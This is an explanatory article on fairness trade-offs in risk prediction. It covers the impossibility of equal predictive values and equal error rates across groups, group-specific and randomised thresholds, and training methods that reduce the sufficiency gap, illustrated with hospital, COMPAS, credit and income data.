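The cause is easier to see in odds, meaning the chance of being ill divided by the chance of not being ill:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

A high-risk label multiplies the odds of illness by 0.75 / 0.10 = 7.5 in both groups. The odds rise from 0.19 to 1.43 in group A and from 0.35 to 2.64 in group B. A low-risk label multiplies the odds by about 0.28 in both groups. Because group B starts with higher odds, its odds are still higher after either label.

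### Chouldechova's identity and its exceptions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged this relationship to explain the dispute over COMPAS. With FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the label has no false positives and both rates are 0. Castelnovo and colleagues therefore state the conflict for labels with at least one false positive.

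That exception equalizes only the PPV. If the new model found 75% of ill patients and never flagged a healthy one, its PPV would be 1 in both groups, but 4.5% of patients labeled low-risk in group A and 8.1% in group B would be severely ill. For the NPVs to be equal, the model would also have to find every ill patient. The only other way to satisfy both criteria is to be wrong about everyone, which is just as informative once the reader knows to reverse the label. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) covers both cases with the condition that the prediction must determine the outcome with certainty.

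When the outcome has more than two values, an imperfect predictor can satisfy both criteria even if the groups' outcome rates differ. Benger and Ligett construct one in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. A simpler example is a population where 10% of one group and 20% of another have one of two diseases, and the two diseases are equally common among the ill in each group. A label that shows without error whether someone is ill, but not which disease they have, satisfies both criteria. Grazioso and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups and outcomes, the two criteria cannot both hold if the model sometimes gives the same label to people with every possible outcome and some people with that label belong to a group whose outcome rates differ from the population's.

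Chouldechova considers the effects of different compromises for COMPAS. One is to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white defendants' rate while also matching their PPV of 0.59. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then rise from 0.28 to around 0.7. Another is to equalise both error rates and accept unequal predictive values. If Black defendants had the white defendants' error rates, their PPV would be 0.70 and their NPV 0.60 by Bayes' rule, compared with 0.59 and 0.71 for white defendants. The sufficiency gap would rise from 0.05 to 0.11. Chouldechova suggests that unequal PPVs may be preferable in at least some cases, because equalising only one error rate can worsen the disparity in the other.

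### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Ill patients have the same average score in both groups.
- Healthy patients have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. The last two conditions are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match.

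The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in group A add up to 160, the number of severely ill patients, and those in group B to 260. If healthy patients in both groups average x and ill patients average y, then:

840x + 160y = 160

740x + 260y = 260

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions, such as giving everybody the base rate as their score.

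Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a score can still violate them. Groups D and F in the previous section both had a base rate of 0.38 and a calibrated score, yet their ill patients had average scores of 0.61 and 0.76. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to human decision makers.

### Flagging the same share of each group

Independence conflicts with both of the other criteria. The share of a group that a model flags is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, these shares can match only if TPR equals FPR, and then the label is unrelated to illness. The new model flags 20.4% of group A and 26.9% of group B.

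Matsui Smola and Smola also show how far a model must depart from these two criteria. The difference in shares flagged plus the larger of the two error-rate differences must be at least the base-rate difference times (TPR − FPR). For the new model, this minimum is 0.10 × 0.65 = 0.065, which equals its difference in shares flagged.

For independence and sufficiency, a group's base rate equals:

p = share flagged × PPV + share not flagged × FOR

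If every term on the right side of the equation is the same for two groups, their base rates must be the same too. A perfect prediction is no exception this time, because it would flag 16% of group A and 26% of group B.

The hospital's original model flagged 20% of each group and had a sufficiency gap of 0.10. Any model that flags 20% of each group must have a gap of at least 0.0625, which occurs when the PPVs are equal and the false omission rates differ by 0.125. Pursuing independence can therefore work against sufficiency, and in some experiments training for independence raised the gap.

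### What the conflict means for a care programme

The hospital could instead choose a model with equal predictive values. Both models flag 473 of the 2,000 patients, including 315 of the 420 who are severely ill, so they make the same number of mistakes.

| | Equal error rates, group A | Equal error rates, group B | Equal predictive values, group A | Equal predictive values, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
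| Labelled high risk | 204 | 269 | 153 | 320 |
| Severely ill patients found | 120 (75%) | 195 (75%) | 102 (64%) | 213 (82%) |
| Chance of illness if labelled high risk | 59% | 72% | 67% | 67% |
| Chance of illness if labelled low risk | 5% | 9% | 7% | 7% |

If error rates are equal, a severely ill patient has the same chance of being found in either group, but patients labeled "low risk" are almost twice as likely to be severely ill in group B as in group A. If predictive values are equal instead, a doctor can read the label the same way for everyone, but the model misses 36% of severely ill patients in group A and 18% in group B. A health system has to choose between these on ethical grounds.

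When predictive values are equal and the label produces both false positives and false negatives, the group with the higher base rate has a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate. In a care programme, the higher true positive rate helps ill patients in the sicker group. For courts, Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. With COMPAS's false positive rates and a gap of 12 months, the average penalties differ by about two and a half months.

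Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that the fairness of the clinician's final decision is what matters. A doctor who knows that "low risk" means a 5% risk in one group and a 9% risk in the other could follow up more of the second group's patients. But people can also add bias. Grote and Keeling cite a criminal justice experiment in which participants who departed from an algorithm's assessments tended to raise the risk scores of Black defendants and lower those of white defendants.

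### How close a model can come to both

A more accurate model reduces the conflict. If the model had a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.02 in both groups A and B, the sufficiency gap would be about 0.025 instead of 0.09.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score nearly satisfies their three conditions, either it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. But even when the conditions hold to within 1%, their bound allows base rates to differ by about 0.105, so it places no restriction on groups A and B.

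Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, also object that the theorem measures accuracy by the average score of people who have the outcome. For example, suppose 99 of 101 people are ill, and a label flags one ill person and one healthy person as high risk. Of the 99 people labelled low risk, 98 are ill, so a low-risk label counts as a score of 0.99. Ill people then have an average score of about 0.98, although the label is right for only two of the 101 people.

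Their own theorem uses more familiar measures and assumes that both labels and both outcomes are reasonably common in each group. If sufficiency and separation both nearly hold, then either the groups have nearly equal odds of the outcome, or PPV, NPV and the true positive and true negative rates are all close to 1 or all close to 0.

Gultchin and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on the largest of four group differences, those in PPV, NPV and the two error rates. The results fit the theorem. One model judged whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher, with the digits grouped by colour. The groups' base rates were 0.69 and 0.29, but the model was wrong only about 4% of the time, and all four differences were between 0.033 and 0.040.

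Equal predictive values and equal error rates were harder to achieve together on social data. For a model predicting high incomes, the differences between men and women were 0.099 in PPV and 0.118 in NPV, which implies a sufficiency gap of about 0.11. For a model trained on a US education survey, the gap was about 0.17, though each test included only about 160 people from the smaller group. On the COMPAS data, the penalty reduced the difference in true positive rates from about 0.20 to 0.09 but left a PPV difference of 0.12. The researchers report that the penalty reduced accuracy relatively little.

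For each level of deviation from separation, Benger and Ligett find the smallest deviation from sufficiency that any predictor can achieve, however it is trained. The resulting curve is convex because predictors can be mixed. If a hospital scores a random half of its patients with each of two predictors and records which one it used, both deviations are the averages of the two predictors' values. If the data contain everything that group membership reveals about the outcome, the curve also falls steadily to zero. A model with full sufficiency may therefore gain a lot of separation by giving up a little sufficiency. The curve is not guaranteed to have this shape when predictors output a single yes-or-no label, because a mixture of two such predictors has four possible outputs.

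Their analysis also yields an exact relationship. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

Deviation from sufficiency = deviation from separation + information the outcome gives about the group − information the prediction gives about the group

A prediction cannot reveal more about group membership than the data behind it do, so full sufficiency is impossible if the data reveal less about group membership than the outcome does. For example, suppose the hospital had only a blood test whose results were distributed identically in groups A and B. Any label based on the test alone would be expected to flag the same share of each group. Because the groups have different base rates, their predictive values could not then be equal. Benger and Ligett warn that developers can create this problem by deliberately removing group membership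 from the data.

A model that can use both calibrated scores and group membership can sometimes satisfy sufficiency with little loss of accuracy. In their 2026 paper, Benger and Ligett found that the most accurate label with equal predictive values was right for 86.8% of borrowers in the FICO data, compared with 88.2% without the requirement. For predicting high incomes in California, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%, and the remaining differences in PPV and false omission rate averaged less than 0.005. They also found that, among the labels that satisfied sufficiency, the one closest to separation was often about as accurate as the most accurate one.

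## Can the choice of thresholds close the gap?

A hospital can close the sufficiency gap by changing who gets the high-risk label, without changing its model. This usually makes the label less accurate and often gives different labels to patients with the same risk.

Groups D and E have accurate scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 but different numbers of patients at each score. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone produces a gap of 0.09. Raising the threshold to 0.9 gives both groups a PPV of 0.90, but the gap only falls to 0.07. This is because the low-risk label now includes 400 patients with a 60% risk in group D but only 100 in group E. Even if the hospital sets a different threshold for each group, no pair of thresholds gets the gap below 0.07.

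Randomisation allows finer adjustments. To raise group D's PPV to group E's 0.84, the hospital can flag all 100 of group D's patients at 0.9 and draw lots to flag 25 of its 400 patients at 0.6:

(0.9 × 100 + 0.6 × 25) / 125 = 0.84

The other 375 patients at 0.6 lose the high-risk label. Group D's NPV falls from 0.90 to 0.69 while group E's stays at 0.90, so the gap rises to 0.11.

The hospital then has two ways to reach a gap of 0. It can make group E's low-risk label as unreliable as group D's by flagging only a random 296 of the 500 patients in group E who score 0.6 or 0.9. Or it can restore group D's original labels and lower group E's PPV to 0.66 by flagging 161 of group E's 500 patients with a 10% risk, in addition to everyone it already flags.

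| Rule | Flagged (D, E) | PPV (D, E) | NPV (D, E) | Gap | Severely ill patients flagged, of 850 | Correct labels, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 500, 500 | 0.66, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.09 | 750 | 1,650 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 100, 400 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.07 | 450 | 1,550 |
| Equal PPVs only | 125, 500 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.90 | 0.11 | 525 | 1,575 |
| Both equal, higher PPV | 125, 296 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0 | 354 | 1,436 |
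| Both equal, lower PPV | 500, 661 | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 766 | 1,521 |

The last rule leaves all of group D's labels unchanged. It closes the gap by labelling another 161 people in group E as high-risk, only about 16 of whom are severely ill. If the care programme had 1,000 places, the hospital would have to turn away sicker patients to make room for these 161 people.

The rules in the last three rows require the hospital to know each patient's group when it assigns the label, and records of race are often incomplete. These rules also treat patients with the same risk differently. Under the rule that equalizes only the PPVs, a patient with a 60% risk has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the high-risk label in group D and is certain to get it in group E. A rule that openly depends on race may also be unlawful. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally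 forbids lenders from using race to decide on applications. In health care, whether such a rule is lawful depends on the country and on what the label is used for.

### When the best rule excludes the sickest patients

Baumann and colleagues worked out which rule serves a decision maker best when PPVs must be equal. Let α be the benefit of flagging someone who has the outcome, and β the benefit of flagging someone who doesn't, which is normally negative. With no fairness requirement, the best rule flags everyone whose risk is above −β / (α − β). If the PPV is fixed in advance, the total benefit is:

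number flagged × [α × PPV + β × (1 − PPV)]

Only the number flagged can still vary. If the expression in brackets is positive, the decision maker should flag as many people in each group as the required PPV allows.

If the required PPV is above a group's base rate, the best rule is an ordinary threshold: it flags people from the highest risk down until the average risk of those flagged falls to the required PPV. But a threshold can't bring a group's PPV below its base rate, since even flagging everyone gives a PPV equal to the base rate. If the required PPV is below the base rate, the best rule starts with the people at lowest risk and leaves out those at highest risk.

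Suppose group D shares the hospital with a small group H, which has 60 patients at 0.6 and 40 at 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 flags everyone in group H, giving a PPV of 0.72, compared with 0.66 in group D. The most accurate way to equalise the PPVs is to leave group D's labels unchanged and flag all 60 of group H's patients at 0.6 but only 15 of its 40 at 0.9. The 25 patients who lose the label each have a 90% chance of severe illness. Raising group D's PPV to 0.72 would avoid this, but 250 of group D's patients at 0.6 would lose the label, and there would be more mistakes overall.

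Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated loan applications. Their bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without a fairness requirement it lends to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The two groups have repayment rates of 0.39 and 0.60. When the groups are the same size, equal PPVs require thresholds of 0.44 for the first group and 0.08 for the second, so the group that repays less often faces the stricter standard. When the second group is a tenth as large, the bank's best way to equalize PPVs is to accept that group's applicants with up to an 84% chance of repaying and refuse those with a better chance.

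The rules for equal false omission rates mirror these. If the required rate is above a group's base rate, the best rule gives the low-risk label to the people with the highest risks.

The researchers also trained a model on the COMPAS data and compared white and non-white defendants under three sets of priorities. In the second and third rows below, one kind of mistake counts ten times as much as the other. Their predictive values imply these sufficiency gaps:

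| Worse mistake | Common threshold | Gap with common threshold | Gap with equal PPVs | Gap with equal false omission rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Detaining someone who would not reoffend | 0.85 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Releasing someone who reoffends | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.035 |

Equalising one predictive value narrows the full gap in some rows and widens it in others. The gap of 0.115 comes from thresholds of 0.98 for white defendants and 0.62 for non-white defendants, which equalise the false omission rates at 0.40 but leave PPVs of 0.99 and 0.76. The gap of 0.075 comes from thresholds of 0.27 and 0.05, which equalise the PPVs but would mean detaining almost every non-white defendant.

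### When group-specific thresholds are enough

A hospital can check in advance whether equal PPVs might require it to pass over its sickest patients. The check uses the most accurate rule that has no fairness requirement. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) proves that if this rule's PPV in every group is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group, then every best rule with equal PPVs is a set of group-specific thresholds, with randomisation only at the threshold itself.

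Groups D and E pass this test because the lower PPV, 0.66, exceeds the higher base rate, 0.47. The most accurate rule that equalises their PPVs is the one in the third row of the first table, and it widens the full gap. Groups D and H fail the test because 0.66 is below group H's base rate of 0.72. Zeng and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that no set of thresholds is optimal when the test fails and the group with the lower PPV makes up a large enough share of the population.

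The test is easy to pass when the outcome is rare. A group's PPV is never below the threshold, so the groups pass whenever all their base rates are below it. With a threshold of 0.35, groups A and B, whose base rates are 0.16 and 0.26, would pass if their scores were accurate.

Zeng and colleagues turned this result into an algorithm, FairBayes-DPP. It estimates everyone's risk with an ordinary model and then checks the condition. If it fails, the researchers recommend a different fairness measure. If it holds, the algorithm tries many thresholds for one group and, for each, finds the thresholds that give the other groups the same PPV. It keeps the combination with the lowest total penalty for mistakes.

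The disparity measure is the sum of each group's distance from the overall positive predictive value (PPV). With two groups, this sum equals the difference between their PPVs, because the overall PPV lies between them. In simulated data with base rates of 0.2 and 0.6, the algorithm reduced the difference from 0.113 to 0.038, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. Much of the remaining 0.038 is probably due to chance, because tests on 5,000 people showed an average difference of 0.046 without any correction when both base rates were 0.2 and the true difference was 0.

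The method also worked on photographs of celebrities. For a model that predicts whether annotators rated a face attractive, the PPV difference between men and women fell from 0.169 to 0.075, with accuracy almost unchanged. For "big lips", the difference fell from 0.115 to 0.023 and accuracy fell from 71.7% to 70.6%. One attribute, "young", did not meet the condition. The researchers did not report NPVs, so we can't tell from these results whether the full sufficiency gap shrank.

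### Finding a rule that equalises both predictive values

Benger and Ligett solve the full problem exactly for scores that are calibrated within each group and take a limited number of values. They plot each possible rule for a group as a point, with PPV on one axis and false omission rate on the other.

Suppose the hospital flags half of group D, which has a base rate of 0.38. Then:

0.38 = 0.5 × PPV + 0.5 × FOR

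All the rules that flag half the group therefore lie on one straight line. A random choice is at one end, with a PPV and false omission rate of 0.38, and the threshold of 0.5 is at the other, with a PPV of 0.66 and a false omission rate of 0.10. Mixing the two rules gives any point in between. No rule can go past the threshold's end, because flagging the highest scores maximizes the PPV for a given number of patients flagged.

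Repeating this for every possible share of flagged patients fills in a region that contains all the pairs the group can achieve. Thresholds form the corners of its outer boundary, and randomising among patients with one score traces the boundary between corners. For group D, the boundary between the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6 is:

FOR = (0.35 × PPV − 0.228) / (PPV − 0.63)

By the formula, the lowest false omission rate that group D can have at a PPV of 0.84 is 0.31. For group E, the lowest is 0.10. If both groups must have a PPV of 0.84 and the same false omission rate, that rate can't be below 0.31, so group E's low-risk label has to be less accurate than its scores allow.

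A rule with a gap of 0 needs a pair that lies in both groups' regions. The algorithm finds the best such pair as follows:

1. It takes each group's score values, the share of the group with each score, and the group's share of the population.
2. It calculates the corners of each group's boundary and the curves that join them.
3. It finds the range of PPVs that both groups can achieve, starting at the higher of the two base rates.
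4. It divides this range at every corner and at every point where the two boundaries cross. Within each piece, the group with the higher false omission rate sets the limit for both.
5. It calculates the cost of mistakes at the ends of each piece and at any low point in between, which only requires solving quadratic equations.
6. It converts the cheapest pair into a probability of flagging each score in each group.

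The search can stay on the boundary because, for a given total number of flagged patients, a higher PPV always means fewer mistakes. The user can also give missed patients and false alarms different weights.

For groups D and E, with both mistakes counted equally, the best pair is a PPV of 0.66 and a false omission rate of 0.10. The share of each group to flag follows from its base rate:

Share flagged = (base rate − FOR) / (PPV − FOR)

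This gives 0.50 for group D and 0.66 for group E, which is the last rule in the first table.

That rule randomises only among group E's patients with a 10% risk, so nobody loses the label to someone at lower risk. This isn't always possible. Baumann and colleagues prove that when risks vary continuously, the best rule with equal PPVs and equal false omission rates must pass over some higher-risk people in favour of lower-risk ones in every group but one. The other zero-gap rule in the table also does this, because it picks 296 patients at random from those at 0.6 and 0.9.

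Replacing the lottery with a doctor's judgement could reopen the gap, even though it would seem more humane. If doctors chose the sickest of group E's patients with a score of 0.1, the group's PPV would rise above 0.66 and its false omission rate would fall below 0.10. The rule's calculations depend on patients with the same score being interchangeable.

### Results for credit, reoffending and income

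The cost in accuracy was small in all three of Benger and Ligett's datasets, but the averages hide changes in who gets each label.

In the FICO credit data, where the positive outcome is repayment, the rule with a gap of 0 raises the PPV for Black borrowers from 0.79 to 0.91, the same as for white borrowers. It uses a stricter threshold for Black borrowers, so fewer of them would get loans. The false omission rate becomes 0.23 for both groups, higher than either group's original rate, which means a larger share of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid.

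For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett gave each score the reoffending rate of all defendants with that score, whatever their race, and treated the result as calibrated. Thresholding these rates at 0.5 gave a gap of about 0.03. The most accurate rule with a gap of 0 lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 65.6%. It labels Black defendants high risk from a score of 5 upwards, but does not use a threshold for white defendants. Lowering the threshold for Black defendants gives more of them the high-risk label and reduces their PPV from 0.68 to 0.64.

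A rule that makes the label mean the same thing for every group can thus refuse more Black borrowers and label more Black defendants high risk. But among the COMPAS rules with a gap of 0, the one closest to separation changes only white defendants' labels, and its accuracy is 65.3%.

The California income data gave a more realistic test, because the researchers had to estimate the calibrated scores and then apply the rule to new people. Between men and women, the original model's PPVs differed by an average of 0.036 and its false omission rates by an average of 0.033. The new rule reduced the sufficiency gap from about 0.035 to 0.004. Even with a tenth of the calibration data, both differences typically stayed below 0.01.

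### Where the method stops working

The guarantee depends on the scores being right. Benger and Ligett prove that if no score is wrong by more than ε in either group, the PPVs and the false omission rates can each differ between the groups by at most 2ε, so the sufficiency gap is also at most 2ε. Suppose 100 patients in group E have a score of 0.6 but a true risk of 0.9. The algorithm would calculate that flagging 107 of the patients with a score of 0.1 lowers group E's PPV to 0.66, but the actual PPV would be 0.71. The hospital would believe its gap was 0 when it was about 0.025. The method also can't correct a poor choice of outcome, such as predicting cost instead of illness.

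For some pairs of groups, no rule that gives both labels in both groups can make their false omission rates match. Every patient in group H has at least a 60% risk, so group H's false omission rate can't be below 0.60. Group D's base rate is 0.38, so any useful low-risk label there must have a false omission rate below 0.38.

Benger and Ligett note that sufficiency can formally hold even if a group receives only one label, because there is then nothing to compare between groups for the other label. In the extreme case, a hospital could satisfy sufficiency by labeling everyone in one group high risk and everyone in the other low risk, but the labels would give no information about patients beyond their group.

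Adding groups makes a solution harder to find, because the chosen pair must lie in every group's region. With many groups there may be no such pair, so Benger and Ligett suggest looking instead for rules that minimize the differences.

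## Can a model be trained to have a smaller gap?

Training can shrink the sufficiency gap, at least on benchmark data. In the two main papers that train models to reduce it in yes-or-no predictions, the gap fell by 65% to 84%, while accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Both papers use the healthcare example to explain why the gap matters, but neither tests its method on healthcare data.

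### What ordinary training already does

Ordinary training tries to minimize the score's average error on past cases, with no fairness requirement. A loss function measures the error. Squared loss, for example, is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, so a score of 0.3 for a patient who turns out to be severely ill has a loss of 0.49.

Liu and colleagues proved that a score close to the best possible one must also be close to sufficiency. Their benchmark is the score that gives each person the true chance of the outcome among people with the same recorded features in the same group. The excess risk of any other score is its average loss minus the benchmark's. With squared loss, this equals the average squared distance between the two scores. The theorem is:

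Gap for scores ≤ 4 × √(excess risk / κ)

The gap here is their own version, which compares each group with the whole population at every score. The constant κ depends on the loss function. It is 1 for squared loss and about 2.9 for logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

If every patient's score were wrong by 0.05, the excess risk would be 0.0025 and the gap could be at most 0.20. If every score were wrong by 0.125, the limit would be 0.5, which is already the largest value this gap can take. The theorem is a weak guarantee for any particular model, especially as people usually can't calculate the excess risk from real data. It is more useful for predicting that the gap will shrink as the model improves. The limit is looser for smaller groups, and is five times as high for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up 25%.

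With squared loss, excess risk has three sources. The model may have had too few training examples, it may be too simple to represent the real pattern, or the recorded features may leave out something that group membership would reveal. Suppose that patients with identical records have a 20% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another group of the same size. A score that cannot distinguish the groups will assign all these patients a 25% risk, and the gap will be 0.05 however many training examples the hospital collects. Adding group membership, or features that reveal it, to the records would remove this part of the gap.

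The guarantee covers only the outcome used in training, so a model trained on cost can have a small gap for cost and a large one for illness. Better training also does not produce separation. Liu and colleagues measure separation by comparing average scores among people with the same outcome, and they prove a minimum violation for the benchmark score. Groups A and B have base rates of 0.16 and 0.26, each 0.05 away from the overall rate. If the features and group membership left 60% of the variation in illness unexplained, even the benchmark score would violate separation by at least 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

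### Tests on income and reoffending

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on Adult, a census dataset of 48,842 people. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided the scores into ten bands and compared the groups' outcome rates in each. Men and women with similar scores had similar outcome rates, as did people of different races. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, presumably because other features partly revealed gender and race. The groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every band, but overlap is a lenient test because small groups have wide intervals.

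The researchers got stronger evidence by varying how they trained the model. As they added examples, the loss and the gap fell together, and the gap between races approached zero. When they removed features or restricted the model in other ways, the loss and the gap both rose. The violation of separation did not shrink with more data.

The results were less clear for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, described by seven features. The gap for race fell as the researchers added training examples, while the violation of separation settled at about 0.05. The gap for gender stayed at about 0.03 throughout. Some score bands held so few defendants that the researchers switched to eight bands based on quantiles. The estimated gap depends on the number of bands, so its exact size means little.

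### Why the guarantee does not cover labels

In groups D and E, each patient's score equals their true risk, so the scores have an excess risk of 0 and a sufficiency gap of 0. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to these scores still produces labels with a sufficiency gap of 0.09.

The theorem does apply to a label treated as a score with two values, but the limit it gives is loose. Suppose the hospital replaced "high risk" with 0.75 and "low risk" with 0.10, the overall illness rates for the two labels. Every flagged patient's true risk is 0.6 or 0.9, so the new score is wrong by 0.15 for all of them. The excess risk is about 0.011, which limits the gap for scores to 0.42, while the actual gap is 0.045. More training data would not lower the limit, because the error comes from giving patients with risks of 0.6 and 0.9 the same score.

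### One best predictor for every group

Methods designed to reduce the gap change what a model extracts from each patient's record. They use a neural network with two parts. The first turns the record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the second, called the predictor, turns the representation into a score. The methods seek a representation for which the best predictor is the same for every group.

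For example, a representation might keep only how often a patient saw a doctor last year. Three visits might indicate a 10% risk of severe illness in one group and a 20% risk in another whose members struggle to get appointments. Each group would then need its own predictor. If the representation kept blood test results instead, the same results might indicate the same risk in both groups, and a single predictor would then be best for everyone.

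With squared or logistic loss, a group's best predictor gives that group's outcome rate at each value of the representation. If the best predictors match across groups, the groups have the same outcome rate at each value, which is sufficiency. Shui and colleagues prove this for scores. Using a threshold to turn scores into labels can still create a gap between groups, so only experiments can show how much the labels improve.

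The idea is closely related to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a technique for making models work in unfamiliar settings. Zhao and colleagues give the example of recognising a cow whether it stands on grass or in a desert. In fairness research, groups take the place of settings. The standard version, IRMv1, adds a penalty that is large when a small change to the shared predictor would substantially alter the loss for any group.

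### Implicit path alignment

Shui and colleagues' method, implicit path alignment, places one optimisation inside another:

1. The inner optimisation keeps the representation fixed and trains a separate predictor for each group.
2. The outer optimisation adjusts the representation to minimise the total below, and the process repeats.

loss in group a + loss in group b + (c / 2) × (distance between the two predictors)²

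The constant c sets how much it matters that the predictors match.

The outer step is difficult because changing the representation also changes the best predictors. One solution is to store every step of the inner training and work backwards through them, but the computing time grows with the number of steps. The implicit method needs only the end point of the inner training. At a group's best predictor, no small change to the predictor reduces the loss. Differentiating this condition shows how the best predictor moves when the representation changes.

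The shortcut gives only an approximate direction for improving the representation. If the inner training stops early, the possible error in that direction grows with c, so a stricter fairness requirement needs more exact inner training.

Shui and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives, adversarial debiasing and fair mixup, aim for independence. A third, one-step alignment, resembles the new method but compares only the first step of each group's training. The groups were comments about Black people and comments about Asian people in the first dataset, and men and women in the second.

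| Method | Toxic comments: accuracy | Toxic comments: gap | Attractiveness ratings: accuracy | Attractiveness ratings: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.768 | 0.173 | 0.780 | 0.210 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.760 | 0.291 | 0.785 | 0.165 |
| Fair mixup | 0.758 | 0.343 | 0.792 | 0.160 |
| IRMv1 | 0.753 | 0.057 | 0.795 | 0.086 |
| One-step alignment | 0.755 | 0.048 | 0.797 | 0.086 |
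| Implicit path alignment | 0.760 | 0.051 | 0.794 | 0.074 |

For toxic comments, implicit path alignment cut the gap by more than two thirds and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both methods built for independence made the gap much larger for the comments but somewhat smaller for the photographs, so training for independence does not always worsen sufficiency.

All three methods that look for a shared best predictor did well, and the experiments do not clearly show which is best. Each figure is an average of five runs. One-step alignment beat implicit path alignment by 0.003 on toxic comments, but the standard deviations were 0.008 and 0.012. The gap's fall from 0.173 is far too large to be variation between runs.

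The researchers also predicted numerical values, using the regression version of the gap. For law students' grades, the gap fell from 0.160 to 0.091 and the average squared error rose from 0.190 to 0.198. For incomes, the gap fell from 0.246 to 0.051 and the error fell slightly.

In these tests, each group kept its own predictor. A hospital that copied this design would need to know each patient's group to make a prediction, as it would with group-specific thresholds. The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the representation. If the two predictors had become almost identical, either one would work about as well for everyone, but the published results do not include a test of this.

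The results also give only the total gap, so they do not show whether labels became more reliable for the group that the original model served worse or less reliable for the other group.

### Many small groups

Implicit path alignment is hard to use with many groups. Comparing the predictors of 200 groups in pairs would involve 19,900 distances, each with its own constant to choose. Some groups may also have too few examples to train a reliable predictor. Ordinary training is also less reliable when groups are small, because a large model can fit a small group's training examples closely and still predict badly for new members.

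In their other 2022 paper, Shui and colleagues therefore train a single predictor for all the groups. Each round starts with a random selection of groups. The inner step trains a temporary predictor for each selected group, with a penalty for moving far from the shared predictor. The temporary predictor for a group with few examples can thus use information from the other groups. The outer step moves the shared predictor closer to all the temporary ones. The final model uses only the shared predictor, so it does not need anyone's group as an input.

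The theory behind this method limits Liu and colleagues' version of the gap to at most four times the average distance between the shared predictor and each group's own best predictor. If the same features indicate different risks in different groups, no shared predictor can be close to every group's best predictor, so the limit will stay high.

The first test used Amazon reviews by 200 people, with each reviewer as a group. Each had written 75 to 400 reviews, and the model had to predict whether a review was positive. The gap was about three percentage points smaller than with ordinary training, with a slight loss of accuracy. The second test used toxic comments about four racial groups. The gap fell by 3 to 3.5 points, and accuracy hardly changed.

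These reductions are not comparable with the fall from 0.173 to 0.051, because they are measured on scores and use a different formula. Chance also inflates the estimates for small groups. If a reviewer has ten reviews in a score band where 70% of all reviews are positive, the reviewer's own rate will typically differ from 70% by about 12 percentage points, even if the score satisfies sufficiency perfectly. Some of the remaining gap in the Amazon data is probably this kind of noise.

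The gap was small and accuracy was high when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was very weak, the temporary predictors overfitted their few examples, and when it was very strong, they learned almost nothing and accuracy fell to 55%. The gap was large in both cases.

### Choosing the training examples

Zhao and colleagues change the data rather than the model. They argue that a large network can satisfy the IRM penalty on its training examples while still relying on misleading features. The image model in their experiments has 11.4 million parameters, but the dataset has only about 200,000 photographs.

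Their method, a form of reweighting, gives every training example a probability of being used. The inner step draws a sample using these probabilities and trains a model on it in the ordinary way. The outer step calculates the model's IRMv1 penalty on examples from the full dataset and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. Most probabilities eventually approach 0 or 1, which leaves a fixed training set of 5,000 comments or 10,000 photographs.

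For a model that identifies hair colour, the method raised the share of training weight on blond men from under 1% to about 20%, the same as for dark-haired men. Blond and dark-haired women each ended up with about 30%, so both hair colours became equally common within each sex. If a hospital did the same with illness, its training data would show illness as far more common than it is among its real patients, and the model's scores would need recalibration before a doctor could read them as risks.

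In the table below, each cell gives accuracy followed by the sufficiency gap.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Implicit path alignment | IRMv1 | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.768, 0.173 | 0.745, 0.091 | 0.753, 0.068 | 0.763, 0.028 |
| Hair colour | 0.956, 0.210 | 0.938, 0.092 | 0.946, 0.088 | 0.953, 0.045 |
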